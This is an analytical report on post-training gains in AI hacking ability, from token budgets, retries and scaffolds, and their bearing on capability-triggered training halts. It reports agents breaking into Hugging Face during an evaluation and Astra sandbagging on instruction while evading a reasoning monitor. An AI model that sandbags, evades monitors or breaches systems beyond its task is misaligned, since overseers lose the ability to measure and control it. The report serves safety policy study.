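# Gains in AI hacking ability after training ends, and what they mean for training halts triggered at a cyber threshold

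## What a cyber threshold measures and what a training halt stops

A cyber threshold is a level of hacking ability that a company or government names in advance as too dangerous without further measures. One possible measure is a training halt, an agreement to stop training more capable models once a model's test result reaches a set value, called the trigger. But a model can get better at hacking and score higher on the same tests after its training ends, if people write better software to run it, give it more tools or pay for more computing time. How effective a halt is therefore depends partly on the size of those later gains and partly on what the threshold measured.

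### Astra, August to November 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced a conclusion its staff had reached the night before. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model the company had not yet released, showed such an advance in coding and hacking that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI acted on this doubt without waiting for a firm finding, which amounts to a kind of safety margin. It paused internal work on Astra only where that work did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

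In a separate pause that overlapped with this one, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller training runs were under way, the largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

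OpenAI dropped the tentative wording on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), saying it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It explained that the model could find unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access" and build attacks on them, across many well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, but at first limited the advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Other users could have it review code for security holes but not write exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

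OpenAI paused training of its strongest models again in late September, after more incidents of agents getting out of control, and resumed in October with stronger protections and the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to Mehraj's Reuters article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

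OpenAI made these decisions about its own work, and no other developer agreed to stop anything. OpenAI had restarted the large run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. The August pauses gave it time to build safeguards, a more modest aim than preventing the development of stronger models.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training sets the weights. Inference is running the model without changing them, and it happens every time someone sends a request. A fixed model is one whose weights no longer change. A hosted model is one whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, as OpenAI does with Astra. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

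On its own a fixed model reads text and writes text. It cannot open a file or connect to a network. Engineers turn it into an agent, a system that acts towards a goal over many steps, by wrapping it in a scaffold, which many of them call a harness. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, argues that such software must have four parts:

- a loop that alternates the model's reasoning with actions and their results
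- tools through which the model can observe and change its surroundings
- some way of deciding what the model sees at each step, because it can take in only a limited amount of text
- controls, such as limits and checks, that do not depend on the model's obedience

In a typical hacking test, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a test machine and shows the model the output, and the model writes another command. This repeats until the model succeeds, gives up or uses up its token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write in one attempt (a token is a fragment of a word). De Macedo stresses that the scaffold, or harness, is built around the model and doesn't modify it, so it can keep improving long after the weights have stopped changing. He also distinguishes it from the "evaluation harness", the software that hands out test tasks and marks the results. Engineers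 call both a "harness", so a report that someone "changed the harness" can mean either a better agent or just a different way of marking.

"Post-training" is even more misleading. In the industry it means a late stage of training, in which developers adjust the weights further after the model has learned from its main body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, uses the term this way when it describes building protections for teenage users into Astra's post-training. A halt on training would ordinarily cover that work. A post-training enhancement comes after that stage. It is any technique that improves a model's performance after its main training has ended, at a small fraction of that training's cost. Better scaffolds, extra tools, better prompts and larger token budgets all qualify, and none of them changes the weights. A short,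 cheap round of further training on a finished model also qualifies, although it does change the weights.

GPT-6 Cyber shows how unclear the reach of a training halt can be in practice. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a variant of Astra and reports that it scored 48.45% on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, against Astra's 42.43%. On another suite, FrontierCyber, it solved 90 challenges and Astra solved 96. A strict halt would have prevented the variant if OpenAI made it by training Astra further, but not if the difference lay mostly in the surrounding system.

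### How testers measure hacking ability

Most hacking tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or a machine, and the model scores only if it retrieves the string. Sandbox Bench, one of OpenAI's internal tests, contains 22 such puzzles, each with source code and an isolated environment. Astra solved ten of them and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. These puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, but they become less useful as models improve. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that it has retired its older capture-the-flag set because recent models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

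A cyber range is closer to an actual intrusion. It is a simulated computer network in which the agent has to carry out a multi-step attack, such as breaking into one machine and using it to reach a protected one. Many agents that can solve each step as a separate puzzle might still lose track of a long operation. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for this before release with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long offensive tasks. Astra solved nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59%. For an attacker who can retry, the number of tasks solved at least once matters more than the average success rate.

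OpenAI also had its experts watch Astra attack real software in a laboratory, without suggesting any ideas to it. The model received source code, standard research tools and a goal. It produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

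### High and Critical

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up hacking operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. High models need safeguards against misuse before external release. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at this level.

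A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a complete attack of a novel kind against hardened targets. The harm OpenAI has in mind is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a Critical model, the company committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

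*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls levels like these capability thresholds, meaning abilities, named beforehand, at which additional safety measures become necessary, possibly including a pause. It contrasts them with compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. The paper recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds, because compute is a very crude proxy for danger and estimates of risk are still unreliable. But compute has one advantage when ability rises after training, because a better scaffold raises a fixed model's measured ability without changing the computation spent on training it.

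### Three readings of "the model crosses the threshold"

A claim that a model has crossed a cyber threshold could be about the model alone, the model in the tester's scaffold, or the model in the best scaffold anyone will ever build for it.

If a cyber threshold is read as a claim about the model alone, nobody can test it directly, because a language model without tools cannot break into anything. Evaluators can at most test how well the model explains hacking to a person, which is little evidence of how well it could carry out an autonomous attack. This reading is appealing because the weights are the only part of the system that stays fixed.

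A cyber test score reflects the model, scaffold, budget and targets together. In the laboratory attacks on the browser and an operating system, OpenAI used its standard Codex scaffold at the highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. Irregular worked in sealed environments without the public internet and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone who saw only Irregular's results might have doubted that Astra met the Critical definition, a doubt that OpenAI's results would have removed. Because the targets also differed, the comparison can't show how much the scaffold contributed.

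The capability that matters for harm is what a model can do with the best scaffold anyone will build for it. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as a proxy for risk, and attackers don't have to use the tester's scaffold. Testers can't measure this capability directly, because the best scaffold does not exist yet, so they have to estimate it. Drawing out the best performance a model can give is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the model could score with better elicitation.

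OpenAI's wording suggests that tools count but doesn't specify whose. In the 2025 framework, the condition about zero-days refers to a "tool-augmented model". The September 2026 version uses "the model", but the accompanying explanation mentions "the right tools and access". For Astra, it made no difference whether the threshold assumed the tester's setup or the best future scaffold. The best future scaffold will be at least as good as Codex was in August, so a model that crosses the threshold in the tester's setup also crosses it in the best one. The two readings give different results for a model that falls somewhat below the threshold in the tester's setup but crosses it with the best scaffold.

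### What a halt stops, and the problem

Rules for a capability-triggered halt need four things: a named level of ability, a test with a trigger, a list of the activities that stop, and a condition for starting again. In OpenAI's framework, further development stops at the level called Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The company's leadership decides whether a model has reached that level, on the advice of an internal safety group that weighs benchmark scores and expert tests. An international halt would presumably need a less discretionary trigger, and the proposals for one differ in how much they cover.

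A training halt stops the production of new and stronger weights. Unless the rules say otherwise, people can keep running existing weights and improving the scaffolds around them. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in went beyond training. It also paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, which it could do because the models were on its own machines.

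Testers examine a model over a few days, with one scaffold and one budget, but people may run its weights for years while scaffolds get better. In OpenAI's own browser test, the experts would have recorded no working attack if they had stopped after 24 hours. In the Astra system card, OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" and says that longer runs, other scaffolding, and more prompting or fine-tuning might get more out of the model.

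A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures. These results suggest what Astra could conceal when instructed to, but they are not evidence that it concealed anything in the hacking tests.

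Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 published flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspects that memorization helped. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead.

The timing mismatch causes two problems for a halt. A model that tests safely below the trigger can cross the cyber threshold a year later with the same weights, without any halt having begun. If a halt does begin, existing models can keep getting better at hacking while it lasts, and some people conclude that stopping training would achieve little. The usual answer to the first problem is an elicitation margin, which means setting the trigger some distance below the threshold. How wide that margin should be, and whether gains during a halt defeat the halt's purpose, depends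 on how much a fixed model can improve.

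## More tokens and more attempts for the same model

The simplest way to get more hacking ability out of a fixed model is to run it many times on the same task or let each run go on for longer, and neither takes any knowledge of hacking. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that using ten times as many tokens improved results on simulated attacks by up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". The operator does have to get an agent running, but RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that this is rapidly getting easier, partly because chatbots can help beginners with the installation.

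### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs at the same task can go quite differently. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents on several simulated networks, reports high variance from run to run. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

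1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success. Fourteen attempts raise the chance to just over 50%, and 59 raise it to just over 95%. If each attempt has a 1% chance, ten attempts give about 10% and a hundred give 63%. An attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed, where p is the chance per attempt, which is 20 attempts at 5% and 100 at 1%.

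The p in this formula is the chance of solving one particular task, whereas test reports mostly give averages over many tasks. Suppose a model averages 5%. If it has a 5% chance at every task, ten attempts at each would solve about 40% of them. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, ten attempts would still solve 5%. Real test suites fall somewhere between, so putting an average score into the formula overestimates the gain from retries.

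### When retries work and when they fail

Retrying helps more when there is a way to tell which attempt worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, tested this on seven benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on general tasks and found that running attempts in parallel had limited value because the models were poor at picking out the correct answer among their attempts.

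In hacking, an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked, because it produces the flag or gives control of the machine. Code that has to pass a test can be checked in a similar way. A note by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, collects earlier results on repeated attempts. AlphaCode, a code-writing system, solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. In domains where no program could check the answers, the common ways of choosing among many samples stopped helping after several hundred.

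Retries also fail when every attempt contains the same mistake. If a model does not know about a class of flaw, or always starts from the same wrong assumption, then p is close to zero and a large k helps little. McFadyen and colleagues set their software to end a run once the model had given three equivalent answers in a row. On three of their benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine and software repair, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended this way, often with most of the budget unused. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar problem within single long runs. Its agents were tasked with improving other models through further training, and on a set of school mathematics problems they made about 90% of their gains in the first half of the token budget. The remaining 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points, because the agents kept refining their initial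 strategy and rarely replaced it.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. RAND observed one model using the progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. When attempts build on each other like this, the formula would underestimate their combined effect.

Against a live target, a failed attempt can make later attempts harder or impossible. Many login systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a failure can alert the defenders, lead them to harden the system, or close that route for good. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p) and each failure has a 20% chance of getting the attacker shut out (d). The chance of ever succeeding is then p / (p + d − pd), or about 21%, even with unlimited attempts. If failures never got the attacker shut out,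 the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually.

The chance of detection may be fairly high at present. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described current models' attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* also left warning signals when they faced defences. But alarms only protect systems that somebody monitors. An attacker who can get a copy of the target's software can rehearse on it in private, as OpenAI's experts did with Astra and the browser, and approach the real target with an exploit that already works. Detection therefore limits retries much more when an attacker is moving through someone's network than when they are writing the exploit.

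### Cost per success

If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying spends an average of c/p to succeed. Irregular proposes that testers report this expected cost per success alongside the success rate. They can estimate it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful runs.

Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. On a challenge about the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On a harder challenge involving moving between machines and exploiting a recently published flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. A single successful run of the harder challenge cost only $7.15, because the agent stops when it reaches the goal. Most of the money went on failed runs that continued to the limit.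 Irregular argues that testers should treat tasks like these as practically solved. That seems right when the attacker is a criminal group that can attack many targets and needs only a few attacks to work.

The measure also changes how to read a score of zero, because failing a task after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence of a model's limits than failing one that testers abandoned after $2.

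These dollar figures depend on conditions that an attacker may not share. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models solved nine of ten challenges, but the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when the agents had to find and rank targets across a wide domain. Falling token prices, on the other hand, make attacks cheaper. Irregular suggests publishing token counts as well as dollars, since a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year with the same model.

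Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran several models on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. With spending capped at $0.80 per challenge, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% at $1.03 per solve. With a cap of $2.10, it solved 86.4% at $1.45 per solve. From their totals, the additional solves cost about $4.60 each, well above the average but still very little money. GPT-5.5 had much less to gain from the higher cap, because it solved 94.1% and most of its successes cost less than $0.80. On a separate test of investigating past intrusions from log files, doubling DeepSeek's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They conclude that extra budget helps attack tasks more than defensive investigation, though their evidence for the defensive side is one old public dataset.

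After experiments in which GPT-5.2 built working exploits in all six of his test scenarios, Heelan (2026) argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that a state or group's hacking would soon be limited by how many tokens it can process, and no longer by how many hackers it employs. His argument fits exploit writing better than intrusions into defended networks, where failed attempts have consequences.

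### Longer runs: the AISI and Irregular study

Testers can split a token budget across many attempts or use it on one longer attempt, which lets the agent back out of dead ends and continue. Until late 2025, longer attempts rarely helped much, because models lost track of what they had done and recovered poorly from failures. Testers could therefore set modest limits on attempt length and assume they were missing little.

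In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published evidence that this assumption no longer held for hacking, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation tested leading models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns (steps of the agent's loop). Both condensed each run's history as it grew, to keep it within the model's text limit. Success rates rose with the budget for older and newer models alike, and the newer ones gained more. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test with a 10-million limit would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

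The long runs were cheap, costing around $10 on average at AISI's limit and less than $60 at most. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. This kind of testing is expensive because it requires many tasks and several runs of each.

AISI summarises the results as a rule that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over five points. The next five points would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and the five after that 200 million. The rule has to break down eventually because no score can exceed 100%.

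The rule also means that a budget can be too large to be economical. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success is high at small budgets, where few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows and more runs succeed, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who wants the cheapest success would stop each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest and start a new one, but a tester who wants to know what the model can do has to let runs continue past that point.

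AISI states three limits on its results. The findings cover only hacking tasks. They don't show exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a long run. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more runs.

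The steady rise may come from the mix of tasks in a test. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI analysis of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets the agent finish another group of longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating such results as evidence that tokens can substitute for ability. A longer job needs more tokens just as it needs more working hours, so a test that cuts the job off understates what the model can already do. Using extra tokens to make up for missing ability gives much poorer returns. The Redwood piece gives the example that, for tasks that are easy to check, eight times the tokens might double the length of task a model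 can manage.

### The cyber ranges

AISI also tested how the token budget affects performance on cyber ranges, using seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range, called The Last Ones, was a corporate network with a 32-step attack, and the other was an industrial control system with a seven-step attack. Performance rose in line with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off at any budget tested. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

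At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. That increase came with new models, while the 59% gain came from a larger token budget alone. The 59% appears to be relative, which would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. AISI later reported that the model averaged 16 steps in runs of up to 100 million tokens, a little under two extra steps per doubling of the budget. The best single run in the study completed 22 steps. AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, though its later posts put the whole range at 20 hours. On the industrial system, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

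Within a couple of months, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of the corporate range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its results were still improving at that limit. A later version of the same model finished the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens.

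Repeated attempts can matter even when each one is unlikely to succeed. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished the range once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. One success in ten is weak evidence about the true rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%. But if the rate is near 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

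This holds only if the attacker can repeat the attempt. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The 2.5-million-token cap

AISI's best-known measure of progress in hacking uses a much smaller budget than these. It is a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, AISI estimated that the horizon for 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what the models can do.

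AISI kept the token cap so it could compare models and still get a measurable result. The longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. With a larger budget, the newest models succeed at almost every task, so the tests can no longer measure where they start to fail. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

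AISI has since estimated that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the best current models from roughly two hours to 14, and that of one slightly earlier model from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The 14-hour figure probably depends on extrapolation, because it is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar effect from a separate group, Lyptus Research, which measured a 50% horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex of 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours at 10 million.

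The cap also makes progress look slower. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a large budget. A trigger based on the capped figure would therefore tend to miss more of a model's ability as models improve.

### Where the gains run out

McFadyen and colleagues looked for the point where extra tokens stop helping. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with far larger token budgets than usual, and added AISI's existing results on 71 hacking puzzles and The Last Ones. Every run used the same simple scaffold, and the models could submit answers repeatedly. The table compares typical published budgets with the larger ones tested.

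| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
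| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The hacking results look different. On the puzzles, all ten models that AISI had tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high but not perfect average, which qualifies the earlier finding that the ranges showed no plateau. In this study, "still improving" means a gain of at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so some of these curves may have been nearly flat.

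McFadyen and colleagues also compared ten short runs with one long run on the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On the mathematics and software tasks, where an agent builds up work in a persistent environment, they added only three to six points, and the newest models gained the least. The comparison did not include hacking, but a network intrusion also depends on built-up work, so long runs probably matter more there than repeated short ones.

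For software, METR's results suggest that gains from extra tokens stop earlier. In the 2025 study that introduced its time horizons, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rate to plateau. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that continued scaling may not hold for all software engineering tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly reports a plateau for every release period it examined. These results may not apply to the newest models, since AISI saw the change in hacking only with models from November 2025 onwards. AISI also mentions a test of rebuilding whole programs from scratch, in which a recent model kept making progress on up to a billion tokens. METR's Joel Becker writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that even METR is unsure of the limits of token scaling, and suggests that it works best on large projects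 that split into parts.

More recently, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks outside hacking, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but at the largest budgets each doubling added less than the one before. AISI's rule of equal gains per doubling would overestimate the gains at those budgets.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found a similar slowdown in hacking itself. They tested two open-weight models on ExploitBench, where each task awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full exploit. Left alone, the agents gave up in more than nine runs out of ten with much of their 2,000-turn limit unused. When the runs continued past that point, the average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek's model and from 3.02 to 5.39 for Xiaomi's. But DeepSeek's model gained 1.57 points between turns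 101 and 200 and only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Extra turns had almost stopped helping by then, though the model could still improve. Both models made further gains within the same 2,000 turns when Kang and colleagues changed how the scaffold managed the record of earlier work.

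## Better scaffolds, tools and prompts around the same model

A better scaffold changes what an agent does with each chance at a task, while extra tokens and retries give it more chances to do what it already does. Kang and colleagues, for example, changed the agent's behavior by managing the record of its earlier work differently. Improvements like this take more engineering time than computing time, and anyone who can send requests to a model can attempt them. Their value for hacking is harder to measure than that of extra tokens, because researchers have rarely tested one model with two scaffolds on the same hacking tasks.

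### What each part of a scaffold repairs

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six jobs: selecting what the model observes, managing the text in the model's view, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing results, and checking the work while enforcing limits. Each job makes up for something a bare model does badly or can't do.

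Tools are the most basic addition. An agent with a command line can in principle do almost anything the machine allows, but more specific tools prevent mistakes. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold for software work that gives the model little more than a command line, and added four tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files. On ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent has to recreate a whole program from scratch, the file tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.57 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 3.54.

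A tool also has to report failure in a form the model can use. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five leading models in several scaffolds on general computing tasks and read the records of many of the runs. The PI scaffold sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned, so the model got no sign that anything was wrong. The OpenHands scaffold ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This rule ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with the content missing. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

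Memory matters because a long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, and the agent may then stop or lose track of what it found earlier. Scaffolds can condense the history, or store findings outside it and fetch them when needed. When Hu and colleagues added condensing, the two models read 54% and 77% less text, but their scores fell by 4.86 and 3.85 points. Hu and colleagues think the shortened history left out requirements and debugging details that the agents needed later.

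Another way to keep the history short is to divide the work. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a small scaffold for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A planner keeps a written outline of the operation, picks the next task and hands it to an executor. The executor runs the commands and reports back, and the scaffold discards that executor. The next executor starts with an empty history, so a confused attempt at one task does not affect the next. Compromised accounts and other findings go into a separate store that the planner consults before choosing a task.

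Dividing the work helps only if the helpers have the right jobs. When Hu and colleagues gave helpers tasks specific to the benchmark, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, the two models gained 5.91 and 4.46 points. Helpers with generic roles, such as designing the architecture or generating tests, lowered the scores. A simple to-do list brought only small gains.

Checking and control address the best-known failure of agents, which is repeating one command over and over. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) call this tunnel vision in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They ran an open-weight model on 200 puzzles from New York University's hacking competition, with a limit of 30 turns, and it failed about 193 of them in an average run. On average, 60.5 of the failures ended with output in a format the scaffold could not read, 31.5 with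 a history too long for the model, and 21.5 with the agent repeating itself. Better scaffolding could in principle prevent all three, which together make up more than half of the failures. The model might still have failed many of the puzzles, because an agent also tends to repeat itself when a puzzle is too hard for it.

A scaffold can also control how much an agent explores before it starts writing. Hu and colleagues give two examples from ProgramBench. An agent in mini-SWE-agent, asked to recreate a data-processing program, ran the original 133 times to see how it behaved and passed 24.7% of the tests. In a fuller scaffold, the same model ran it 43 times and passed 68.2%. With a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent checked the original only three times before it started writing, and passed 61.7%. In the fuller scaffold it checked 45 times and passed 75.2%. Hu and colleagues picked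 these cases as illustrations, so the size of the gains is not typical. Across the benchmark, their full scaffold added 7.37 points for Qwen and 6.21 for DeepSeek.

Prompts are the easiest part to change. An engineer can add solved examples, ask the model to reason step by step, or describe a procedure that has worked before. The gains from these changes are measured in different units on different tests, so it is hard to say which are large.

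### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure post-training enhancements on one scale. They converted each published gain into the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. They sorted the enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning (a short round of further training).

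Suppose developers train a model with an amount of compute C, and with the enhancement it reaches a score of p*. Let C′ be the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*, assuming that its developers also trained it efficiently. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′ / C

GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS, which tries several courses of action and compares them, beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so LATS helped as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute. The table gives one example of each type.

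| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual, arithmetic and date questions; none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on several benchmarks | none | about 10 times |
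| Scaffolding | LATS | over 10 on short programming problems | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A fine-tuned copy of the model rates 100 candidate answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| Data for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions to coding puzzles, after a program has checked them | over 22 on a coding benchmark | about 0.04% | unchanged |

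"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures an enhancement's gain by how many times more training compute would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the enhancements it reviews had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. These figures are mostly lower limits. If a small model with an enhancement beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute, but nobody knows how much larger the plain model would have had to be to match it. The one-time compute needed to develop an enhancement was typically below 1% of the original training compute and sometimes below 0.01%, though engineers' work was also needed.

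The measure is useful for analyzing a training halt because it expresses a scaffold's benefit in terms of training compute, which a halt restricts. An enhancement with a gain of 5 improves performance on a given benchmark as much as training with five times the compute.

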